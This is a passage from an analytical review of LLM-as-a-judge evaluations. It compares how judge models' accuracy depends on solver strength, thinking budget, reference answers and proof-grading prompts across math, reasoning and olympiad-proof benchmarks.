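| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.1%, 78.2% | 74.5%, 66.4% | 61.2%, 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.2%, 76.9% | 72.3%, 69.2% | 62.4%, 79.6% |
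| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.4%, 64.1% | 69.3%, 57.1% | 58.0%, 70.2% |

Stephan and colleagues conclude that harder problems are harder to judge. Overall accuracy fits this, but accuracy when exactly one answer is correct doesn't, since both Qwen judges did best there on MATH. Much of the overall decline therefore seems to come from how often both answers are wrong. The judges in the table gave "both wrong" as only 6 to 8% of their verdicts, so they lose accuracy on datasets where both answers are often wrong.

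The table has another case of a better solver being a worse judge. Qwen2.5-72B solved 73.9% of the MATH problems and Llama 3.1 70B solved 47.1%, but Llama judged answers to them more accurately.

When only one of two answers was correct, judges did well if it came from the generally stronger solver and badly if it came from the weaker one. On MATH, Llama 3.1 70B picked the correct answer 94.6% of the time when Qwen2.5-14B was right and Gemma 2 2B was wrong, but only 14.5% of the time when Gemma was right and Llama was wrong. Self-preference could contribute to the lower figure, but Llama did about as badly on GSM8K, at 15.0%, when Gemma was right and Qwen2.5-14B was wrong.

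Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly and that judges respond to their style. As evidence, they report that simple classifiers trained on word choice or part-of-speech patterns predicted about 70 to 75% of the judges' verdicts. However, always guessing "both correct" would match more than half of the verdicts of most of the judges they studied. Wording can also indicate which model wrote an answer or how hard the question was, so the classifiers' accuracy doesn't show that style caused the verdicts.

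The choice of questions could also explain the result. A problem that Gemma 2 2B solves and Qwen2.5-14B gets wrong is unusual. It may mislead strong models, including the judge, or Gemma may have been lucky, or the official answer may be wrong. The GSM8K result is based on only 20 cases from a set of 1,319 problems, so a few wrong official answers would noticeably affect it. A judge unaffected by style would also do badly on problems selected this way.

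A judge of this kind can rank solvers well and still be poor at picking answers. The large judges consistently preferred the better of two solvers overall. But when Stephan and colleagues used each judge's picks as final answers, the best result was an average gain of 0.9 points over the better solver alone. A majority vote among the two solvers' answers and the judge's own answer was at least as accurate on average.

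### Student answers and machine answers

The judges studied so far graded only machine-written answers. *RealMath-Eval* also tests judges on human answers. For 14 exam problems, it has 224 answers by high-school students, 16 per problem, and 224 by small open models instructed to write like students. Experts marked all the answers step by step, and the judges received a reference solution and the marking scheme.

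The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average of (judge's mark − expert's mark)². Lower is better.

| Judge | Student answers | Machine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 |

All four judges did worse on student work, although DeepSeek's two scores are close. In a check of 50 student answers, two human graders differed by only 0.18 on the same measure.

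Of the top two judges, Qwen is ahead on student answers and Gemini on machine answers, and the same happens if we count marks that are off by at least two points. But the swap in mean squared error depends on one student answer, to which Gemini gave 11 points out of 14 and the expert gave 2. Because errors are squared, that answer alone adds 81 to Gemini's total squared error of about 663. If Gemini had matched the expert's mark, its mean squared error would have been 2.60, ahead of Qwen's 2.67. The gap between these two judges and the other two is much larger and appears for both student and machine answers.

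#### Are students' mistakes too unfamiliar?

*RealMath-Eval* attributes the gap to the unpredictability of student reasoning. To measure this, the researchers split faulty passages into steps and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, predict how each step would continue. If C is the text so far and T is the set of tokens (words or parts of words) in the actual next step, the score for that step is

LL = max p(t | C), over all t in T.

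The score for the next step is the highest probability that the model assigns to any token in that step as the next word. Each passage gets the score of its most predictable step. The average score was 0.11 for students' errors and 0.33 for machine errors, and probes from two other model families gave similar results. Embeddings of machine errors also formed tighter clusters.

The clusters are weaker evidence than they seem, because the small models wrote several answers to each problem while the student answers came from many different people. A model that answers the same problem two or three times will often repeat its mistake. Removing the Qwen models' answers shrank the difference in how tightly the errors cluster by more than half. The predictability scores show that student errors are less familiar to language models, but not that this unfamiliarity is why judges misgrade them.

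Leniency is a plausible alternative explanation. In the answer that Gemini overmarked by nine points, the student had replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini identified the error but gave credit for the later work, while the expert judged that the error invalidated most of it. In another case, a student reached the right area of a triangle but skipped required steps. The expert gave 9 points out of 14, while Gemini gave full marks on the assumption that the student had done the missing algebra. In both cases Gemini followed the student's reasoning but marked more leniently than the expert. If students skip more steps than models do, a lenient judge will make larger errors on student work.

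Simple fixes didn't close the gap. When Gemini was told to verify the work before grading it, the share of its marks that were off by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. The top two judges still matched the expert's mark less than 40% of the time after seeing two graded answers to the same problem. The researchers also rewrote 72 misgraded answers in a standard style, but the marks for 89% of them were still off by at least two points, so untidy presentation is probably not the main cause.

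With only 14 problems, the results may depend heavily on a few marking schemes. If a judge misreads one scheme, it may misgrade all 16 answers to that problem. When errors on the same problem have a correlation of ρ, 224 answers carry about as much information as

224 / (1 + 15ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.2 would reduce the effective sample to 56. The student answers were also handwritten, and software had to transcribe them, so some transcription errors may remain despite the researchers' checks.

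### Separating the author from the domain

A test that uses a different model's answers in each domain can make one judge look better at math and another look better at logic puzzles, even if they are equally good at both. Suppose that in both domains, judges P and Q each reject 70% of other models' wrong answers but only 50% of their own. If the test uses P's answers for math and Q's for the puzzles, P will reject 50% of wrong answers in math and 70% in the puzzles, while Q will do the reverse.

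The simplest precaution is to use the same solvers in every domain and to exclude the judges being compared and closely related models. If a judge's own answers have to be included, evaluators should report the results for them separately. Roytburg and colleagues' control can then show how much of the difference comes from authorship.

A solver may be strong in math and weak at puzzles, so using the same solvers in both domains doesn't make their errors equally easy to catch. A better test includes several solvers of different strength in each domain and reports each judge's true positive and true negative rates for each solver. A change in the judges' order between domains is better evidence of a domain effect if it appears with most solvers, particularly if these include solvers with similar accuracy in both domains.

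A test built like JudgeBench should draw its answer pairs from several authors, so that no single model's weak spots determine which questions it contains. Both answers in a pair should still come from the same author, or a judge could score well just by favoring the stronger model. If the judge will grade people's work, the test needs answers written by people in both domains, preferably a few answers to each of many problems.

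## Thinking time and supplied answers

The ranking of two judges can also reverse when only their settings change. These settings include the thinking budget, which is the number of tokens a judge may write before its verdict, and whether the prompt includes the correct answer. The best thinking budget depends on the domain and on whether the judge has that answer.

### One word or 8,192 tokens

Laddha and colleagues had 16 small judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, grade answers to 32,412 questions from eight datasets. Two solvers, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered every question. The judges saw the correct answer and decided whether the solver's final answer matched it. In the short setting they had ten tokens, enough for "Correct" or "Incorrect". In the long setting they could reason for up to 8,192 tokens first. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts per setting. Three judges always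 reason before answering and would have run out of tokens in the short setting, so only the other 13 took part in both.

In math, 8 of the 13 judges were more accurate with short verdicts, while in general reasoning 8 of the 13 were more accurate with long ones. The table shows results for some of the judges, as an unweighted average over the three datasets in each domain.

| Judge | Math, 10 tokens | Math, 8,192 tokens | General, 10 tokens | General, 8,192 tokens |
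|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 58.7% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3% | 91.9% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4% | 93.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.9% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% |

At least in math, the better budget depends on the judge's size as well as the task, although Laddha and colleagues conclude that it depends on the task's structure and not the judge's capability. All seven judges with 3.8 billion parameters or more did better in math with one word, while all four with fewer than 2 billion did better with the long budget, by 2.5 to 29 points. In general reasoning, the large gains came from judges that had done badly with one word, and the budget changed the scores of Phi-4 and the two largest Qwen3 judges by less than a point.

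At ten tokens, Qwen2.5-7B grades math answers better than reasoning answers by 37 points. With the long budget the gap is 14 points, so most of the ten-token gap was due to the short budget. Laddha and colleagues report that the gap at ten tokens is near 10 points for Phi-4 and Qwen3 judges. This holds for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges, but Qwen3-4B has a gap of 22 points, which shrinks to under 8 with the long budget.

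The token budget can also determine whether two judges rank in a different order in math than in general reasoning. With one-word verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B beats Llama-3.1-8B by about 2 points in math but loses by 25 in general reasoning. With the long budget, it wins by about 2 points in math and 5 in general reasoning. The order of Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 also differs between the domains at ten tokens but not at 8,192. Someone who tested these pairs only with short verdicts would pick a different judge for each domain, even though the same judge in each pair does better in both domains with the long budget.

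### Matching an answer instead of finding it

Because the judges had the correct answer, this test mostly measures whether they can check the solver's answer against it. The prompts include an instruction to ignore the solver's reasoning.

A lack of common sense therefore doesn't easily explain Qwen2.5-7B's low score when it answered with one word. The two solvers were right on about 65% of the general reasoning questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have beaten Qwen's 58.7%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the solvers were right 85% of the time, but Qwen agreed with the labels on only 61% of answers. Even if it accepted every wrong answer, it must also have rejected more than a quarter of the correct ones. It probably failed to find the solver's final choice in a long text, or to match it to the reference, and writing a few sentences first helped.

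The references also differed by domain, with judges receiving a worked solution for math but only the answer for science and general reasoning. WinoGrande, the pronoun test, stores its answers as 1 or 2, which the labeling program converts to letters. If the judges' prompts kept the original numbers, a judge would have had to work out that "1" meant "A". This could explain part of Qwen3-4B's rise on WinoGrande from 71.4% to 94.6% with the long budget. Laddha and colleagues instead credit step-by-step reasoning about the pronoun, but a judge that has the answer shouldn't need to do that.

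Errors in the labels may account for much of the remaining gap between math and general reasoning. On HellaSwag, six judges scored between 79.2% and 79.7% in nine runs. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the need for common sense, but judges with different amounts of it would be unlikely to score so similarly, particularly when they had the correct answer. The same runs scored about 88% on both ARC-Easy and the harder ARC-Challenge. A majority vote of three top judges was hardly better than the best single judge, so the three were mostly marked wrong on the same items.

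A likely cause is that the program sometimes took the wrong letter from a solver's text, so every good judge lost a point for accepting a correct answer. At ten tokens, 60 to 65% of the top three judges' errors came from accepting answers labeled wrong. The judges may still share some real mistakes, and only checking the disputed answers by hand could show how many.

#### Why more thinking lowered math scores

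Most of the loss in math comes from GSM-Plus, a set of school word problems with deliberate changes, such as using different numbers or replacing whole numbers with fractions. With the long budget, Phi-4 lost 6.7 points on GSM-Plus but less than a point on each of the other two math sets. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B show the same pattern.

Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus. Laddha and colleagues found that its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the solver's plausible steps instead of making the comparison it was supposed to make.

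Rounding could be another cause. The labeling program treats two numbers as equal only if they differ by less than about one part in a billion, so it marks 16.67 wrong when the reference is 16.6667. A judge that must answer in one word may reject 16.67 because the numbers differ, while a judge that can reason first may accept it as rounding and be scored as wrong. Rounded answers are more likely in GSM-Plus than in ordinary school problems because of its altered numbers and fractions.

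A long budget can also make a judge more sensitive to its instructions. Laddha and colleagues instructed five judges to act, for example, as a strict reviewer or a lenient teacher. The strict instruction lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 1.4 points when the judge could write only one word and by 11.9 points when it had the long budget, because it rejected more correct answers. But for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, the gap between the best and worst instructions was smaller with the long budget.

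Reasoning had mixed results when judges rated quality with no answer to match. Phi-4 was the best judge of correct and incorrect answers, but its ratings of chatbot conversations had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with those of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, reached 0.57. On news summaries, where people gave the reference scores, Phi-4 was slightly ahead (0.52 to 0.48). The conversation result may therefore partly reflect a similarity between reasoning models and the larger models that supplied the reference scores.

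### Thinking without the answer

Long thinking helps much more in math when the judge isn't given the answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 judges on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, and showed every pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy in the "reasoning" category, which covers math and code. The figures in brackets are the computation used relative to a judge without thinking.

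| Judge | No thinking | Thinking | No thinking, with a reference from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.5% | 70.3% (4.3×) | 50.1% (1.6×) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% | 86.9% (2.9×) | 74.4% (1.6×) |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1% | 96.1% (2.5×) | 85.7% (1.6×) |

Thinking raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 19 points here, but it lowered the same model's score on math by 2.6 points in Laddha and colleagues' test. Thinking also made the judge more consistent. On a sample of math and code pairs, Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict in both answer orders 76% of the time without thinking and 96% with it. In ordinary chat, it scored 95% without thinking and only a point more with it.

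*Reasoning Is Not Free* compares Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with and without thinking, on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Relative to the extra computation, thinking improved accuracy most in math and coding. Gains on safety and knowledge questions were small, and thinking sometimes lowered accuracy. Over all the test data, thinking raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B judge and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B judge.

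One of the math pairs from JudgeBench shows what the judge has to do without a reference. The solution depends on how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the count is

⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8.

The judge without thinking preferred the answer with the more detailed explanation, although that answer had miscounted the factors in 49. The thinking judge did the calculation and picked the correct answer. If the prompt had included the correct answer, 8, the first judge could probably have avoided the mistake too.

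However, thinking can't supply a fact the judge doesn't know. On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the thinking judge argued for the wrong option, while the judge without thinking picked the correct one. The correct verdict was partly luck, because one of that judge's reasons was that the answer committed to a single option, as the question required.

The supplied answer is the most plausible reason for the opposite results in math, because a judge that has it can compare answers instead of checking the calculation. Jayarao and colleagues' results support this explanation, since a reference answer improved Qwen3-4B nearly half as much as thinking did. The smallest judge gained nothing from the reference, so a judge also needs enough skill to use one.

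The tests differ in other ways, though. Laddha and colleagues used pointwise judging, while the other two teams used pairwise judging, and RewardBench's "reasoning" category includes code. "No thinking" also meant something different in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, where the judge still wrote a short explanation. That should have reduced the benefit of longer thinking, so it can't explain why the benefit was so large. A cleaner test would have the same judges grade the same answers with short and long thinking budgets, each with and without a reference answer.

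#### What thinking costs

Laddha and colleagues put the saving from short verdicts at nearly 800-fold. That follows from the ratio of the two budgets, but a judge also has to read its prompt. If the prompt has n tokens, and input and output tokens cost α and β each, the cost of a short verdict relative to a long one is

(αn + 10β) / (αn + 8,192β).

For a 600-token prompt, with output tokens priced at four times input tokens, this is 640/33,368, or about 1/52. The saving is even smaller if the judge stops before the limit. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, thinking used about 19 times as many tokens as a short explanation for the smallest judge and about 6 times as many for the other two.

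A user can save some of this cost by letting the judge think only about the pairs that need it. Asking the judge whether it needs to think doesn't work, since the Qwen3 judges said yes more than 99% of the time. *Reasoning Is Not Free* instead trains a small network, called a router, that looks at the question and both answers and chooses a mode. The training aims for

maximum expected accuracy, subject to expected cost ≤ C,

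where C is the user's budget. New questions may differ from the training data, so the method can also give more weight to training pairs on which the router does badly or spends too much.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B gave the short verdicts, and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave the long ones. The short verdicts were 67.3% accurate, while the long ones were 79.9% accurate but took 4.1 times as much compute. The router reached 80.4% with less than 2.5 times the compute of the short verdicts. It could beat always using the long verdicts because on some pairs only the short verdict was right.

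### Correct, wrong and self-written references

A reference can save the judge work only if it is correct. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that GPT-4 misgraded answers to math questions it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. When GPT-4 solved each question first and was shown its own solution while grading, its failures fell from 14 of 20 verdicts to 3 of 20. Galileo, a company that sells evaluation tools, cites a drop from 70% to 15% on "complex tasks" in its guide *How to Use MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Those percentages match the 2023 result, which comes from a small test of one old model on math.

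Many of the references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench were faulty. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the 40 math and reasoning questions and found that 15 references were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is

½ · |0 · (1 − 3) + (−1) · (3 − 0) + 3 · (0 − 1)| = ½ · |−6| = 3,

but the reference contains a sign error, gives an area of 0 and concludes that the points lie on a line. A judge that trusts this reference will reject the correct answer and accept one with the same error. If all 15 faulty references had wrong final answers, a judge that always followed them would reject every correct answer to 37.5% of the questions.

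Krumdick and colleagues corrected these references and added 160 finance questions with answers written by experts. Six models answered all the questions, and people graded the answers. The researchers then measured how well judge models agreed with the human grades when the judge had no reference, a reference it had written itself, or one written or corrected by a person. The table gives the agreement (kappa) in each case. It pools math, reasoning and finance, so it can't show whether references help more in one domain than in another.

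| Judge (models of 2024) | All answers | Questions the judge had solved | Questions the judge had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48, 0.52, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.52, 0.59 | 0.21, 0.24, 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42, 0.53, 0.78 | 0.62, 0.54, 0.74 | 0.21, 0.34, 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27, 0.47, 0.72 | 0.48, 0.47, 0.67 | 0.07, 0.12, 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38, 0.37, 0.63 | 0.23, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.59 |

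A human reference helped most on questions that the judge had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o's agreement on those questions rose from 0.21 to 0.67, slightly above its agreement on questions it had solved. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) also found that models with a reference could judge accurately even on questions they had answered incorrectly. A judge's own solving ability therefore matters much less when it has a reference.

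Giving a judge its own reference answer helped little on the questions it had failed, where that reference was probably wrong too. Yet it raised Phi-4's overall agreement from 0.27 to 0.47, with almost no improvement within either group of questions. This is likely because a wrong reference makes the judge reject most answers, which is often correct on hard questions. Doing so can raise overall agreement without making the judge better at telling correct answers from wrong ones on the same question.

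When a judge writes its own reference answer, its accuracy also depends more on how well it can solve the problem. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether better solvers are better judges. Part of the disagreement could come from whether the judges solved the problem first or responded directly to the solver's text.

The benefit of human references in Krumdick and colleagues' test may be somewhat overstated. The human graders had the same references as the judges, so if a reference was wrong or too narrow, a grader and a judge could make the same mistake and count as agreeing. But the experts had checked each finance answer at least twice, and the gains are too large for a few shared errors to explain.

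A good answer key can matter more than a better judge. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed with people more when it had human-written reference answers than GPT-4o did when it had model-written ones. Writing such a key is slow, since each finance question took about an hour to create, but many evaluations already have one. A key is less useful for proofs, which can be correct without resembling the reference.

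References can also change the ranking of judges. Without references, GPT-4o was ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, 0.48 to 0.42, a gap that could be due to chance. With human references, Llama led 0.78 to 0.68, and Phi-4 moved from last of the four to second.

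## Grading arguments when the final answer does not settle the matter

Giving a judge model the correct answer helps because the model can then compare two short pieces of text. This comparison is not enough to grade a proof, and a research proposal has no correct answer to supply.

Suppose a solver has to prove that Ruth sits in chair 3 in the seating puzzle. It writes down the order Ines, Omar, Ruth, Tomas, checks it against every clue and stops. Every statement is true, including the conclusion, but the solver has only shown that Ruth can sit in chair 3, not that she must. A complete proof also has to rule out chair 2, the only other chair that isn't at an end. A judge has to notice this missing case to grade the proof properly.

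When a proof has a gap, the judge has to decide how much it matters. Olympiad graders mark proofs from 0 to 7, and one grader might give an incomplete proof 2 points for a valid arrangement while another gives it 4. A marking scheme, which lists the points for each part of the argument, reduces such differences but doesn't remove them, so a judge's measured accuracy depends partly on how well the expert graders agree.

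### Two sets of graded proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, a Google paper, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade both short answers and proofs. For short answers, the judge had the correct answer and only had to recognize it in another form, such as "all real numbers except −4" for a union of two intervals. It rejected 274 of the 275 answers that human graders marked wrong and accepted 517 of the 525 they marked correct. For proofs, the judge also had a reference solution and grading guidelines, but human experts still graded the proofs for the paper's main results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned only 17.6% of the points when it tried to solve the harder proof problems.

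IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 solutions to these harder problems, along with the experts' marks. Google's internal models wrote the solutions, and the experts could give each one any whole mark from 0 to 7. The team then sorted the solutions into four groups of roughly equal size: "correct" (7 points), "almost" (nominally 6), "partial" (nominally 1) and "incorrect" (0). The first two groups should make up about half the set, but only 34.1% of the solutions have at least 6 points, so the "almost" group must include many with lower marks. Those solutions are hard to grade as simply pass or fail.

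*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* introduced a second set, ProofBench, with 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 competition problems. It also introduced a judge, ProofGrader, which gives a strong reasoning model a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. A weaker model might also grade well with these aids.

### Inexpensive judges with a reference solution

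Grayzel tested this by having three inexpensive open models and two leading commercial ones grade the same random sample of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 57 of which had passed with at least 6 points. Each judge saw the problem, a reference solution and a general four-mark scale, but not the problem's marking scheme.

| Judge | Pass/fail agreement | Passing proofs accepted | Failing proofs rejected | Rank correlation | Cost |
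|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 91% | 86% | 0.62 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 79% | 89% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 93% | 83% | 0.72 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default effort) | 84.0% | 95% | 80% | 0.71 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 91% | 75% | 0.68 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0% | 100% | none | none |

The acceptance and rejection rates in the table follow from each judge's agreement and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-OSS-120B made 25 errors and had an F1 of 0.806. Since

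F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

it must have accepted 52 of the 57 passing proofs, and therefore 20 of the 143 failing ones.

GPT-OSS-120B did as well as Opus at about a hundredth of the cost, but its two-point lead is probably luck. Its 87.5% score was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%, while Opus ran only once. Using the average, and allowing for the 200 proofs covering only 30 problems, GPT-OSS-120B trails Opus by half a point, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3 points behind to 3.4 points ahead. Grayzel had set a margin of 5 points for "no worse", so the result narrowly holds.

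The case for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is weaker than its agreement suggests, because it grades strictly, which raises agreement in a sample where 71.5% of the proofs fail. DeepSeek scores 84% on balanced accuracy, while GPT-OSS-120B, Opus and Gemini all score between 87% and 89%. With only 57 passing proofs, this gap could also be due to chance.

Opus and Gemini agreed more closely with the human graders' ranking of the proofs than the inexpensive judges did. This advantage may not be real either, because the inexpensive judges' rank correlations rose to between 0.70 and 0.74 on all 1,000 proofs. Grayzel didn't run Opus or Gemini on the full set, so it is unclear whether their correlations would have risen too.

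More reasoning helped only some judges. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting in a separate sample of 200 proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.0% at both its default and high settings, although the high setting cost four times as much.

#### A reversal inside one domain

On the full set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash led with 87.3% agreement, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B. When Grayzel then tested the same three judges on ProofBench, with the same prompt and settings, their ranking reversed. The table gives the share of passing proofs accepted, the share of failing proofs rejected, and kappa.

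| Judge | IMO-GradingBench, 1,000 proofs | ProofBench, 435 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81%, 90%, 0.72 | 61%, 95%, 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89%, 82%, 0.67 | 86%, 89%, 0.68 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95%, 72%, 0.60 | 85%, 92%, 0.73 |

All three judges were stricter on ProofBench, accepting fewer of the passing proofs and rejecting more of the failing ones. This helped Gemma, which had been too lenient, and hurt DeepSeek, which was already strict. The shift may be due to the proofs, since different solvers wrote the two sets and ProofBench's failing proofs may have more obvious gaps.

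Gemma's lead over DeepSeek on ProofBench is only 11 proofs, which is weak evidence on its own. But DeepSeek's agreement was 7.2 points higher than Gemma's on the first set and 2.5 points lower on ProofBench, a shift of 9.7 points with a standard error of about 2.7 if the results are independent. Both sets consist of olympiad-style proofs with expert marks from 0 to 7, so the ranking of two judges can reverse without any change of domain. A reversal between a math test and a reasoning test could also happen because one judge is strict, the other is lenient, and the tests differ in how obvious the errors are.

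Combining the judges makes the results more stable. When Grayzel accepted a proof only if all three judges passed it, 85.5% of the accepted proofs on IMO-GradingBench deserved to pass, compared with 74.4% under a majority vote. But the unanimous rule accepted only 77.7% of the proofs that deserved to pass, while the majority vote accepted 91.2%. The same tradeoff appeared on ProofBench, even though the ranking of the individual judges was reversed there.

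### Proofs without a reference

Inexpensive judges do worse when they have no reference solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena. The judges saw only the problem and the proof. On the first two sets, a proof counted as correct only if it had received all 7 points.

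Averaged over the three sets and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. The open models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues had each judge grade each proof three times with the same prompt and counted how often all three verdicts matched. The smaller models trailed by up to 25 points, and even the best of them was 7.6 points behind the least consistent commercial model.

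Grayzel suggests that the accuracy gap disappeared in his test because the reference solution left inexpensive judges with less to work out themselves. In support of this, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of about 87% in both studies, so a strong judge may gain little from a reference. But the studies also used different pass marks, prompts and samples.

The choice of prompt can affect grading more than the choice of model. GPT-5.2 at high effort lost about 27 points under one of the three prompts, which required a strict step-by-step check. That loss is more than twice the gap between the best and worst judges. The judges rejected many correct proofs under this prompt. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge checking a proof line by line may miss a later passage that resolves an apparent problem.

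#### How small judges miss errors

The smaller judges' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. On average, they did so 13.3 points more often than the commercial judges, while the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct proofs. Naik and colleagues found two common patterns in the individual errors. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty step in its own explanation and approved it. Other times it identified a gap, made up the missing argument and gave the solver credit for it.

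A judge could easily fall into the second pattern when grading the seating proof. If it can work out why Ruth can't sit in chair 2, it may supply that case itself without flagging that the solver left it out. Being able to solve the problem almost always helps a judge grade a short answer, but it can lead the judge to overlook gaps in a proof.

Naik and colleagues turned this habit into a check. One of their prompts has the judge try to repair the proof, and then reject it if it needed any repair. They found this prompt and 11 others with an automated search, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept revising the instructions for GPT-OSS-120B. Between them, the 12 prompts led the judge to nearly all of the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The strictest single prompt found 108. (GPT-5 Mini had labeled the errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of its labels.)

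Prompts that find so many errors also reject up to 37% of correct proofs. The researchers therefore ran a second search for a combination of prompts that balanced missed errors against false alarms. The resulting combination calls the same judge 12 times, five times with a general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialized prompts, such as one on whether each theorem applies. A proof passes if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favorable. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The search used neither ProofBench nor Qwen, so the improvement isn't just a result of tuning to them.

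Naik and colleagues conclude that proof checking doesn't require a frontier model. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they compared 12 calls to a small model with a single call to a large one. The large models might also have improved with 12 calls. The comparison is still useful to someone on a budget if 12 calls to the small model cost less than one call to the large one.

### How far judges are from experts

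Pass/fail agreement hides differences in partial credit. To measure these, Ospanov and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of proofs that one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two graders' marks were unrelated. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

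Two experts marked Ospanov and colleagues' 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Their marks had a weighted kappa of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.89, and differed by 0.62 points on average. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. Grayzel, by contrast, describes ProofGrader's agreement as expert-level. The two claims are about different proofs, and the USAMO solutions contain deliberate, subtle errors, which may be harder to find than the ones models make on their own. The USAMO set also covers only six problems.

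Ospanov and colleagues improved the grading by making the judge consider several marks before settling on one. For each mark from 0 to 7, the model writes a defense of that mark. The same model then rates how fair the mark is, on a scale from 1 to 5 that the researchers convert to a number between 0 and 1. With only a limited number of ratings to spend, the method chooses the next mark to examine by the highest value of

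r̄ + c √(2 ln t / N),

where r̄ is the mark's average rating so far, N is how often the model has rated it, t is the current round and c is a constant. The second term favors marks that the model has rarely examined.

The researchers set c to 0.25. The model first rates each of the eight marks once. In round 9 the second term is the same for all of them, so the model rates the highest-rated mark again. In round 10 the term is 0.38 for that mark and 0.54 for the others. If the second rating leaves that mark's average unchanged, the method moves to another mark only if the other mark's rating is less than 0.16 lower. One step on the five-point scale is 0.25, so at this stage only a mark with an equal rating would be rated next.

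Ospanov and colleagues report that this method had a 26.4% higher weighted kappa and 14% less grading error than ProofGrader. It uses extra computation where several marks seem defensible. But the model still rates its own arguments, so if it never detects the missing case in the seating proof, it can give a convincing argument for full marks a high rating every time.

### Professional questions and research proposals

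Outside math, judge models can agree well with experts when experts have broken the grading into specific criteria. *PRBench* (2025) tests models on open-ended questions in finance and law. Professionals wrote a list of criteria for each question, and a judge model decides whether an answer meets each one. The judge agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with each other.

The results are very different for research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts.

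#### How the experts' preferences became labels

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to find out why a defense that passes every test still fails in use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

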